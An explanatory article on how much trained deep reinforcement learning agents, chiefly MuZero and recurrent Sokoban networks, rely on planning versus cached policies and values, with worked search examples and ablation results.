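# How much trained deep reinforcement learning agents plan, and how much they rely on cached policies and values

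## What does it mean for a trained agent to plan instead of using a cached policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. The agent observes its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and observes again. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observation into an action, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After training, the agent can choose a move by working out what would follow from each available move, or by using an answer that comes directly from weights shaped by earlier experience. Many strong game-playing agents do some of both, and it has been hard to establish how much they do of each.

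### A small puzzle

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a walled grid and must get every box onto a target square. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Research levels usually have four boxes on an eight-by-eight floor. The position below has one box (B), one target (T), the agent (A), walls (#) and free floor (dots).

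```
#####
#..T#
#AB.#
#..##
#####
```

The solution takes six moves. The agent goes down and right, pushes the box up, goes left and up, and pushes the box right onto the target. Pushing the box right on the first move is tempting because it puts the box directly below the target, but the level is then lost. The agent would have to stand beneath the box to push it up, or on its right to push it left, and there is wall in both places.

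Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, gave their agent −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level. (Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), whose set-up they followed closely, list a penalty of 0.01 per step in an appendix to *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*.) With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent scores 10.4 for the six-move solution and −12 if it makes the tempting push, because it then loses 0.1 a step until the level times out after 120 steps.

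A policy is a function that gives the probability of each action in a situation. A good policy for this position puts nearly all its probability on "down". A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward, or return, to expect from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. Guez and colleagues write the return as G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t</sub> + γR<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+2</sub> + …, where R is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor, no greater than 1, that can make later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, the starting position is worth 10.4 to an agent that will play the solution, and much less to one that usually blunders.

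Policies and values are cached when training has stored them in the network's weights and the agent uses them without new lookahead. An agent uses its raw policy when it acts directly on the output of its policy network, without search. In the puzzle, the network can take in the picture of the board and output a high probability for "down" without representing the box getting stuck. Training on many levels in which boxes ended up in corners may be enough to produce that output.

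Planning also requires a model, either learned or given, that predicts what follows from an action. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which planning is producing or improving decisions by computing with a model of the environment. A planner facing the puzzle would use the rules to imagine the push to the right and find that no later push can free the box. It would also imagine the route that begins with "down", find that it ends on the target, and choose "down".

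In practice, planners also rely on cached values. Imagining every continuation to the end of a level takes too much computation, so the planner stops each imagined future at some point and uses the value function's estimate there, called the leaf value, in place of the rest. If the value function gives a very low value to a box in a corner, the planner needs to imagine only one step to reject the push to the right. If the value function instead gives that position a high value because the box is next to the target, a shallow planner will push the box into the corner even though it looked ahead.

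Researchers disagree about whether to define planning by an agent's behaviour or by its internal mechanism. Guez and colleagues asked how to classify a network that has learned to emulate a planning process almost perfectly, and chose to judge it by behaviour: whether it generalizes to new layouts, learns from little data, and improves when it has more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour in the environments under study. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They do not require an explicit model, so a network with no built-in planner can qualify. Their definition is more useful for judging how much an agent relies on cached answers, because a stored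 answer and a fresh computation can agree on every familiar level and differ only when something changes.

### Planning while acting and planning while training

An agent can use a model at two times. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) call it decision-time planning when the agent uses the model to select actions, and background planning when it uses the model to update its policy. An agent that only plans in the background could simulate a million Sokoban games overnight, improve its policy network on them, and play the next day from the network alone, without computing the consequences of any move. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared the two in domains that require fast responses. They found that decision-time planning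 did worse in its classical forms but could match or beat background planning in its modern ones.

Several of the best-known agents combine planning and a cached policy in a loop. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself to play board games, and its successor MuZero, which also learns its own model, run a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move. MCTS builds a tree of imagined futures one simulation at a time, guided by the network's policy, which is called the policy prior in this role. The search typically produces a better distribution over moves than the prior, and the network is then trained to predict that better distribution directly. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) uses the established name for this loop, expert iteration.

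The loop amortizes search, meaning that it trains a network to give at once the answer that would otherwise take a long computation. A search might need dozens of simulations to find that pushing right in the puzzle is fatal. After enough training on the results of such searches, the network gives that push almost no probability in a single pass. As the network improves, later searches have less to correct. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the related point that, during training, searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preference may yield many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

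An agent may plan a great deal during training and hardly at all when it acts. In an extreme case from chess, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes networks that play at up to human master strength with almost no search when choosing a move. The strongest of them learned its policy by imitating the moves that a tree search had favoured, so the planning behind its moves took place earlier and in other positions. The paper also identifies a mismatch between training and play, because the training games came from a player that searched, while the searchless network is weaker and reaches a different range of positions on its own.

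### Having a plan and searching for one

Guez and colleagues had argued from behaviour that their Sokoban network plans, but did not define planning precisely. Taufeeque and colleagues, working on the same kind of network in 2024, distinguished representing a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract the coming actions from the network's activations, and if editing those activations changes the agent's later actions in the way the extracted plan predicts. Search is a procedure that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

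Suppose an experimenter reads "down, right, up, left, up, right" out of an agent's activations before it has moved in the puzzle. The agent has a plan. It might have found the plan by comparing that route with the one that begins by pushing right. It might have built a single route piece by piece, working back from the target, without ever representing the alternative. Or it might have stored the whole sequence while training on similar rooms. The experimenter would read the same moves in all three cases, so finding a plan doesn't show that the agent searched for it.

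Inferring a plan from search is also unreliable, because an agent can search heavily without holding any plan that governs its actions five moves later. For example, a tree search may compare hundreds of imagined futures, return only the next move, and start from scratch at the next step.

### Four kinds of experiment

The most direct test is to take a trained agent with a built-in search, remove the search, and let the raw policy act. The fall in score measures how much search was adding when the agent chose its actions, for that network on that task. It doesn't measure what search contributed during training. Measuring that requires training further agents that use search in fewer ways, as Hamrick and colleagues did with MuZero.

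A small fall in performance when the external search is removed could mean that the task needs no lookahead. The rule "never push a box into a corner without a target" is enough to reject the fatal push in the puzzle, and a network can hold many such rules. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that many popular test environments may not fully test sophisticated reasoning, perhaps including some, like Sokoban, that seem to require it. Alternatively, the task may need lookahead, and the network may have learned to replace the external search. Its weights may store amortized answers to positions that were searched many times in training. Or the network may compute the consequences of each move in its own layers, and so lose nothing when the external search is removed. A score on familiar levels cannot distinguish these cases. Testing on unfamiliar levels helps somewhat, because stored answers should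 fail there sooner than a working lookahead.

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) show how much a simple comparison between agents can mislead. They trained small AlphaZero agents on Gomoku and Go, some with a hand-written module that steered the search towards urgent tactical moves, such as blocking a threat, and some without it. They then tested the networks with the module on and off. With the module off, networks trained without it met an urgent threat correctly in 13.8% of Gomoku positions and 0.6% of Go positions, while networks trained with its strict version did so in 26.3% and 33.8%. With the module on, every network they tested came close to 100%, as the design guaranteed. The usual comparison, between an agent that never had the module and one that had it in both training and testing, gives a gain of 86.2 percentage points in Gomoku. With the module off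 during testing, the gain from training with it was only 12.6 points.

The part that the networks had learned was also narrow. In a Gomoku check on a single training run, it contributed 17.3 points on familiar kinds of threat and 1.3 on arrangements absent from training. The players were weak, and a search of 32 simulations stayed on throughout, so the experiment removed only a hint to the search. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about MuZero. But for MuZero too, the strength of the complete agent is poor evidence of what its network has learned.

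Experimenters can also keep the search and vary its budget, the number of simulations it runs before each action. If the score rises with the budget, the agent is turning extra computation into better moves. A flat score is much harder to interpret. The policy may already favour the best move, leaving nothing to gain, the model's errors may compound as it predicts further ahead, cancelling the benefit, or the search may reach positions where the leaf values are wrong. Hamrick and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by replacing MuZero's learned model with the true simulator, so that any remaining problem could not come from the model.

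Neither test applies to a network that has no search to remove or enlarge. Guez and colleagues tested such a network by giving it extra time before it acted. Their DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM) network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and it runs several internal passes per action. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During these steps, the network receives the same observation each time and its chosen actions are not carried out. If the agent then solves more levels, the extra passes improved its play, which one would not expect if the network simply looked up a fixed answer.

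Still, a gain from thinking steps does not show whether the network is searching among routes or gradually repairing a single one. A network may also plan without showing a gain, because thinking steps only measure the benefit of extra computation. It may finish planning in the computation it normally does before its first move. DRC(3,3), which runs three layers three times, already performs nine layers of sequential computation before every action.

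The remaining approach is to alter the network's internal state and watch its actions. Researchers first train a probe, a simple model that reads a particular piece of information from the activations, and then edit the activations to change the probe's reading. The edit is needed because a network can contain information it does not use. One probe from Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) predicted which way the agent would next leave each square, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 72.3 out of 100. When they edited the activations along that probe's direction, the agent's action changed to match in only 7.1% of cases on average. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by members of the same group, gives a reason for such gaps: the earlier probes had put weight on parts of the network that only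 correlated with the plan, as well as on the parts that carried it.

Failed edits also need careful interpretation. The obvious experiment in the puzzle is to change the box's planned direction from "up" to "right" and see whether the agent makes the fatal push, but it may well not. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that edits to a box's direction seemed to work only where they did not lead to an obvious deadlock, perhaps because the activations for the surrounding squares still conflicted with the edit. They therefore added a second score, which counts an edit as successful if the agent follows any of the alternative directions without creating such a deadlock. A successful edit shows that the represented plan drives the agent's behaviour, but not whether the network compared that plan with others. Testing that requires tracking the activations while the plan is still forming.

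## How does MuZero combine search with its cached policy and values?

MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, reported that it matched AlphaZero at the board games without knowing their rules and set new records for average score on Atari. MuZero's tree search uses the cached policy and value function throughout, so the agent's moves depend partly on them even when it searches.

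### One decision, step by step

MuZero's network has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that represents the current situation. In Atari, the input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. A dynamics function, which is the model, takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state from either function and outputs a policy and a value.

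The training does not require the hidden state to resemble the real situation. To imagine a push in Sokoban, MuZero would only need to predict the reward, how good the new situation is and which moves look promising there, without having to represent the resulting board.

The search tree starts from the current situation, called the root. Each simulation walks down the tree from the root, and in every situation s it takes the action a with the highest score under the pUCT rule:

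score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · [c<sub>1</sub> + log((N(s) + c<sub>2</sub> + 1) / c<sub>2</sub>)]

Here Q(s, a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking a in s, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy prior gives a in s. N(s, a) counts the earlier simulations that took a from s, and N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions in s. c<sub>1</sub> is 1.25 and c<sub>2</sub> is 19,652. Q favours actions that have turned out well so far, and the rest of the formula favours actions with a high prior and few visits. The logarithm barely matters in small searches, since it adds less than 0.01 to c<sub>1</sub> after 150 visits and about 0.04 after 800. Returns in Atari can be any size, so MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

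Each simulation moves through the tree until it takes an action that no earlier simulation has tried from that situation. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and the new hidden state, and the prediction function gives a policy and a value for that state. MuZero adds the new situation to the tree, where each of its actions starts with no visits, a Q of zero and a prior taken from the policy. A simulation calls the model at most once, so a search of 50 simulations produces about 50 imagined steps across the whole tree.

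MuZero then passes the result back up the path. If the simulation went l steps deep, its estimate of the return from the root is

G = r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sup>l−1</sup>r<sub>l</sub> + γ<sup>l</sup>v<sub>l</sub>

where r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>l</sub> are the predicted rewards along the path, γ is the discount factor and v<sub>l</sub> is the leaf value. Researchers call this a bootstrapped return, because one estimate of the future (the leaf value) goes into making another. The search averages G into Q for the action taken at the root and adds one to that action's visit count. It does the same for the actions further down, counting the return from each of those points onwards.

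In the one-box Sokoban puzzle, suppose a simulation covers the first three moves of the solution (down, right and up). With γ at 1, these moves contribute −0.3. An accurate value function would estimate 10.7 for the remaining three moves, which gives the correct total of 10.4. Almost all of that total comes from the leaf value. If the value function estimated 2 instead, the total would be 1.7, even though the model had predicted every step correctly.

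Averaging over many simulations gives some protection against such errors. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, argued that a network's errors tend to cancel when a search averages over a large part of the tree. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides and carry the best line back to the root, which can bring the largest errors with it. But averaging only helps if some of the network's estimates are too high and others too low. If a value function overrates every position with a box beside a target, the average over those positions will also be too high.

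When the budget runs out, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into a policy and samples its move from it:

π(a) = N(a)<sup>1/T</sup> / Σ<sub>b</sub> N(b)<sup>1/T</sup>

N(a) is the number of simulations that began with action a, and the sum runs over all actions b at the root. When the temperature T is 1, each action's probability is its share of the visits. A lower T shifts probability towards the most visited action. During Atari training, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25.

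### Where the search relies on cached answers

The prior makes the search computationally feasible by determining which actions get examined at all. In chess, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and still beat the conventional program Stockfish, which searched 70 million. They credited the network with concentrating the search on the most promising lines. However, a good move with a low prior may get no simulations.

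When MuZero's search reaches a leaf of the tree, it uses the network's value estimate instead of searching further. MuZero relies on this estimate even more than AlphaZero did. When AlphaZero's search reached a finished game, it used the true result from the rules, whereas MuZero's search uses the network's value there too.

The prior also limits the damage from bad leaf values by keeping the search near moves the agent usually plays. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function is more likely to be badly wrong after moves the policy rarely makes.

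To see how much the prior matters, suppose the agent has two actions, A and B. Its policy prior gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, but every simulation through A returns 0.5 and every simulation through B returns 0.7, so B is better. The exploration constant is 1.25, and unvisited actions have a Q of 0. The example leaves out the rescaling of Q and the logarithm.

Before the first simulation both scores are zero, and the higher prior breaks the tie in favour of A. A then keeps winning. After ten simulations, all through A, the scores are

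- A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × √10 / 11 ≈ 0.787
- B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √10 / 1 ≈ 0.791

so the 11th simulation is the first to examine B. It finds a return of 0.7, and the next five simulations go to B as well. After that, the two actions trade visits while B slowly gains.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Average return when T is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw policy) | – | – | 0.54 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
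| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 52 | 98 | 0.63 |

With a budget of ten simulations, the search returns the cached choice, A, without having examined B. This is worse than not searching, because the raw policy would have picked B a fifth of the time, whereas all the visits go to A. An agent that always took the most visited action would not switch to B until the 55th simulation. At 150 simulations, B has about two thirds of the visits, and an agent sampling from the visit counts at a temperature of 0.25 would have a 93% chance of choosing it.

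The gradual shift from A to B follows a general pattern. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the visit shares in this kind of search approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σ<sub>a</sub> q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

The first term is the average return of y according to q, the search's estimates of each action's return. KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y departs from the prior p. The weight λ depends on the exploration constant c, the number of simulations N and the number of actions |A|. The result of a search is therefore a compromise between the estimated returns and the network's prior, and the prior counts for less as the number of simulations grows. In the example, λ falls from 0.33 at 10 simulations to 0.17 at 50 and 0.10 at 150.

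### How training amortizes the search

MuZero's training loop goes back to expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for the board game Hex. AlphaZero applied the same kind of loop to chess, shogi and Go, using the rules of each game as its model.

As MuZero plays, it stores its observations, actions and rewards along with the result of each search. Training picks a point in a stored game and runs the model forward for five imagined steps, using the actions the agent really took. It then adjusts all three parts of the network together, so that the predictions at each step come closer to the observed reward, a value target and the search's policy. The error for the policy is

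−Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) log p(a)

where π is the visit-count policy from the search and p is the network's policy. This is smallest when the two are the same, so training amortizes each search into the next raw policy.

In Atari, the value function also learns partly from the search. Its target is the sum of the rewards from the next ten real steps, plus the average return that the search found at the tenth step as an estimate of all later rewards. In board games, the target is the final result.

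Suppose the agent with actions A and B trains on searches of 50 simulations, and the network copies each result exactly. The first search splits its visits evenly, so the network's probability for B rises from 20% to 50%. The next search starts from that prior, examines B on its third simulation instead of its 11th, and gives it 37 of the 50 visits. A third search gives it 44. The raw policy would then choose B 88% of the time with no lookahead, even though each search ran for only 50 simulations. In real training, the gains are less regular because each update moves the network only part of the way toward the search result, and the same weights must also work for every other position.

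Reinforcement learning researchers call what the search does here policy improvement. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Gradient Search* that tree search improves the policy by looking several steps ahead, whereas older methods compared only the immediate options. They also note that search by itself does not generalize to other positions. Because the network generalizes, amortization can produce good moves in positions the agent has never searched.

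The Hex experiments give an idea of how much a network can learn from search. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on 400,000 positions to imitate a tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move and had no network to guide it. The network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. When the network's policy guided the same kind of search, that search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. In this case the cached policy helped far more than doubling the simulations, although the network had learned its skill from searches.

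A network's strength also depends on what it learns to copy from the search. Anthony and colleagues compared training on the move the search chose with training on the full distribution of its visits across moves. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on the distribution was about 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale. The distribution shows when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can focus on the decisions where a mistake would do more harm. AlphaZero and MuZero both train on visit distributions.

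A variant called MuZero Reanalyze makes more use of search in training. It searches positions from old games again with the latest network and uses the new results as policy targets for 80% of its updates. It doesn't use these searches to choose moves. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, the variant reached a median score of 731% of the human level, while the best earlier agent in the comparison, which had no model, reached 431%. Schrittwieser and colleagues also changed several other settings, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the fresh searches.

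### When a small search teaches the wrong lesson

If the agent with actions A and B had trained on searches of ten simulations, each search would have trained the network to play A every time. That would lower B's prior, so the search would need more simulations before it first tried B. With a prior of 0.1 instead of 0.2, B gets its first visit on the 32nd simulation. Each round of training would therefore strengthen the agent's preference for A, even though the search had not tried B.

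In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example in which search does worse than the raw policy. Three actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 0, 0 and 1. The raw policy gets an average reward of 0.2, but an agent that examines only the two most probable actions and takes the better one gets 0. AlphaZero, and MuZero in board games, add random noise to the priors at the root during training so that neglected actions get some visits. Danihelka and colleagues argue that this doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because noise can make an already correct policy worse.

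This problem appeared in their experiments. MuZero failed to learn on a nine-by-nine Go board when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, and in the Atari game Ms. Pacman when it trained with four or fewer. Schrittwieser and colleagues had earlier found that six were enough for it to learn an effective policy in Ms. Pacman, even though the game has eight actions. MuZero can therefore learn from searches that skip some actions, but not reliably.

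Danihelka and colleagues' version of MuZero learned both games with only two simulations per move. It picks the actions to examine by a random draw weighted by the policy, so it sometimes examines an action with a low prior. It then compares those actions using a score that combines each action's random number from the draw, the policy's preference for it, and the value found by the search. They prove that the action chosen this way is on average at least as good as the raw policy's, provided the values are correct.

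They also changed how training treats actions the search never visited, giving them the value of the position under the current policy instead of zero. In the example with A and B, that value is 0.54. If the search examined only A and found it worth 0.5, A would score slightly below B, and training would shift probability towards B before any simulation had tried it.

Grill and colleagues found further evidence that visit counts are a poor training target when MuZero runs few simulations per move. They replaced the counts with the exact solution of the formula that the counts approximate. With five simulations per move in Ms. Pacman, the modified agent did much better than MuZero. Most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the policy's training target, while using it to guide the search or pick moves added little. From about 24 simulations, the two agents performed similarly.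 A weak raw policy may therefore reflect too little search during training rather than a limit on what the network could store.

Standard MuZero fixes its search budget in advance. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, in both training and testing. The algorithm doesn't compare the likely benefit of more search with the extra computation, so it runs as many simulations when one move is obviously forced as when several look equally good. In the example, a prior of 0.05 for B would delay its first visit to the 100th simulation. A search with 800 simulations would find that B is better, but one with 50 would end before trying it.

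## How much does a trained MuZero lose when its search is switched off?

A trained MuZero usually keeps about nine tenths of its score when its search is switched off, but it loses over 40% in Go on a small board and about two thirds in a simulated balancing task. The main evidence is a 2020 experiment in which Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes and compared them on eight tasks.

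### Five versions of MuZero

MuZero uses search to produce its policy targets, to choose its moves during training (which determines the situations the network learns from) and to choose its moves at test time. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in five variants.

| Variant | Policy targets in training | Moves in training | Moves at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
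| One-Step | One-step search | Raw policy | Raw policy | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full search | Raw policy | Raw policy | 68.5 |
| Data | One-step search | Full search | Raw policy | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Raw policy | 90.3 |
| Learn+Data+Eval | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100 |

A one-step search uses only the immediate result of an action and the estimated value of the situation that follows. The One-Step variant also trains its model to predict one step ahead, while the other variants train theirs to predict five. This variant is as close as Hamrick and colleagues could bring MuZero to an agent without a model, but it still plans a little during training, so an agent that never looked ahead might score below 46.7.

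Learn+Data+Eval is ordinary MuZero. Learn+Data trains in exactly the same way but acts from its raw policy at test time, so the 9.7-point gap between them is what the agent loses without search.

The tasks were Sokoban, Go on a nine-by-nine board, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, and three simulated movement tasks. In the movement tasks, the agent makes a cheetah-like body run (Cheetah), makes a humanoid body stand up (Humanoid), or swings up a double pendulum and balances it (Acrobot). The search budget was 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the rest. Hamrick and colleagues trained each variant ten times on each task, with different random seeds, and put the scores on a common scale:

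normalized score = 100 × (score − untrained score) / (full MuZero's score − untrained score)

The untrained score is the agent's score at the start of training. In Acrobot, the untrained agent scored 0.54, Learn+Data scored 202.66 and full MuZero scored 620.07. This gives Learn+Data a normalized score of 32.6.

By these medians, search at test time accounts for 18% of the 53.3-point gap between full MuZero and One-Step, and the two uses of search in training account for the rest. Schrittwieser and colleagues had tested training without search on Ms. Pacman in 2019. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience. The resulting agent learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

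The two uses of search in training help with different tasks. In Sokoban, the Data agent scored 0. It searched before every move in training, but its network was trained on one-step targets and never learned to solve levels. In Acrobot, the Learn agent failed, scoring −0.1. Rewards are rare in this version of Acrobot, and Learn does not use search to look for them. Its model was also poor, since the same variant did earn reward once Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct the agent's observations. In Hero and Minipacman, the Data agent did better than full MuZero, scoring 109.4 and 104.9.

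MuZero didn't need deep searches during training to learn a good raw policy. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the network still reached reasonable strength in every task, including Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt in Minipacman. A two-step search can teach the network about events much further ahead because the value estimates at its leaves already reflect what the network learned earlier in training. The number of simulations mattered more than depth. Increasing it from very low levels improved the raw policy in every task, although too many simulations made it worse in several.

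These results may not generalize, because MuZero's model, unlike many others, doesn't learn to predict observations. Hamrick and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment on five tasks, using models that do. The results were much the same except in Acrobot.

### What the median hides

The raw scores show a much wider range of losses than the median suggests. Sokoban scores are the share of levels solved, and Go scores are the share of games won against Pachi, a Go program set to strong amateur level.

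| Task | Full MuZero | Without search at test time | Normalized score without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 620 | 203 | 32.6 |
| 9x9 Go | 0.72 | 0.40 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 788 | 692 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.97 | 0.85 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 886 | 840 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 310 | 300 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 29,917 | 29,970 | 100.3 |

The median of the eight scores is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, which are Sokoban and Ms. Pacman, so it would be the same even if the scores on Acrobot and Go had fallen to zero. The mean is 81.0, so the mean loss is about twice the median loss.

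Without search, MuZero's normalized score in Sokoban is still 88.1, but it fails 15% of levels instead of 3%. The raw policy may still make mistakes very rarely, because a bad push can't be undone and a single one can lose the level. If a level takes 50 moves and each carries the same chance of a losing error, a 15% failure rate requires an error on only 0.32% of moves, compared with 0.06% for full MuZero. The search would then be correcting about one move in 400.

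For Go, the Elo scale gives a better idea of the loss than the share of games won. Schrittwieser and colleagues used the standard formula, in which a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>), so d = 400 · log<sub>10</sub>(p / (1 − p))

Full MuZero wins 72% of its games against Pachi, which puts it 164 Elo points above Pachi. The raw policy, which plays without search, wins 40%, which puts it 70 points below. Removing the search therefore lowers MuZero's rating by about 234 points. If results against Pachi carry over to other opponents, the raw policy would win about 21% of its games against full MuZero.

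The normalized score for Go also depends heavily on the choice of opponent. Against a program 400 points weaker than Pachi, the versions with and without search would win about 96% and 87% of their games, and the raw policy's normalized score would be 90 instead of 55.5. Against one 400 points stronger, they would win about 20% and 6%, and the score would be 31. The gap between the two versions would be 234 points in each case. The Sokoban result similarly depends on the choice of levels, since very easy levels would hide most of the difference and harder ones would probably enlarge it.

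Without search, agents' scores also varied more across the ten training runs, which the medians don't show. The worst Cheetah agent scored 868 with search and 592 without it, although the medians were only 46 points apart. In Humanoid, the worst scores were 712 and 426. Someone who trained a single agent and ran it without search would therefore have risked a larger loss than the gap between the medians.

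Some of the loss may come from sampling moves rather than from the lack of lookahead. Hamrick and colleagues sampled moves from the raw policy, so a network that gives a losing move a probability of 1% will play it about once in every hundred chances. Full MuZero also samples, but from visit counts that a falling temperature concentrates on the best moves. Training on those concentrated counts should concentrate the network's policy too, but sampling will still sometimes pick a worse move where the probabilities are more evenly spread. Always taking the most probable action might recover part of the loss without any search. This could matter most in Sokoban, where a single error can lose a level, and in Acrobot, where the agent has to hold an unstable balance.

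Planning at test time adds little in Hero and Minipacman, slightly more in Cheetah and Ms. Pacman, and much more in Acrobot and Go. In Sokoban and Humanoid, whether the benefit is small depends on whether one looks at typical scores or at failures. Hamrick and colleagues described the benefit as small in most environments and crucial in Acrobot and Go. Their results support that description, but they don't justify expecting a loss of about 10% on a new task. Six of the eight tasks are video games or movement tasks, and a set with more board games and puzzles might well have produced a larger median loss.

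### The same networks with and without search

The main comparison used scores from the last tenth of training. Hamrick and colleagues also saved the networks at the end of training and tested them with and without search on seven tasks, leaving out Go. Full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents acting without search. This is close to the median loss of 7.5 points in the main results when Go is excluded.

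In their 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a similar test on Ms. Pacman. They trained one network with 50 simulations per move, then evaluated it at several search budgets and with the raw policy alone. Search improved on the raw policy by a consistent margin throughout training. The raw policy always took its most probable action, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

We would expect a lasting gap if training is working, because a search that no longer improved on the raw policy would give it little to learn from. The network can become very strong while the search stays slightly ahead of it. The MuZero paper's final Ms. Pacman agent trained for a million steps, compared with 150,000 in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, and averaged 243,401 points, more than five times the score in that experiment.

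Across all 57 Atari games, extra search simulations improved a fully trained MuZero only slightly. It performed well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the raw policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that the raw policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". Search helped much more in full-size Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues gave two explanations for the small gain from search in Atari. In the MuZero paper, they suggested that the learned model might be less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would limit what a search could find. On a poster about the same work, they instead pointed to the simplicity of the games, writing that the policy network alone had learned to play many of them perfectly.

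The individual scores suggest that the second explanation is right for some games. MuZero scored 864 in Breakout and 21 in Pong, the highest possible scores, in every one of 1,000 evaluation games of each. Search can't improve a policy that already gets the maximum. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored zero even with its search, so removing the search could not have lowered the score. Games of both kinds pull the average benefit of search towards zero, but they provide little evidence about whether a network has learned all it can from search in games where better play is still possible.

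Ms. Pacman is a game of that sort, and the first explanation fits it better. Hamrick and colleagues more than doubled their agent's score there by replacing the learned model with the true simulator in a very large search, although the simulator also gave the agent information that a player would not have.

### Later versions of MuZero

MuZero Unplugged is a version of MuZero that learns entirely from stored games played by another agent. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) tested it on 46 Atari games with three ways of choosing actions: sampling from the raw policy, using the model to look one step ahead and taking the action with the highest value, and running the full tree search. They also trained policies on other targets and tested those in the same three ways. The table gives median normalized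 scores.

| What the policy learned to copy | Raw policy | One step ahead | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored moves | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| Stored moves that a value function rated as good | 155.6 | 153.0 | 172.5 |
| Search results (MuZero Unplugged) | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

Without search, MuZero Unplugged lost 23% of its median score, a larger loss than Hamrick and colleagues found in either of their Atari games. Looking one step ahead recovered 59% of that loss, so much of the benefit of search didn't require a deep tree. Some of it may not have required lookahead at all, because the raw policy sampled its actions while the one-step method always took the best action it found.

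In the other rows, the benefit of search depends heavily on how the policy was trained. Full search tripled the score of the policy that had copied every stored move, good and bad, but added only 11% to the score of the policy that had copied the better moves. Even with full search, neither policy scored as high as the one that had learned from search results did without search. In these games, using search to train the policy raised scores more than adding it at test time to a policy trained some other way.

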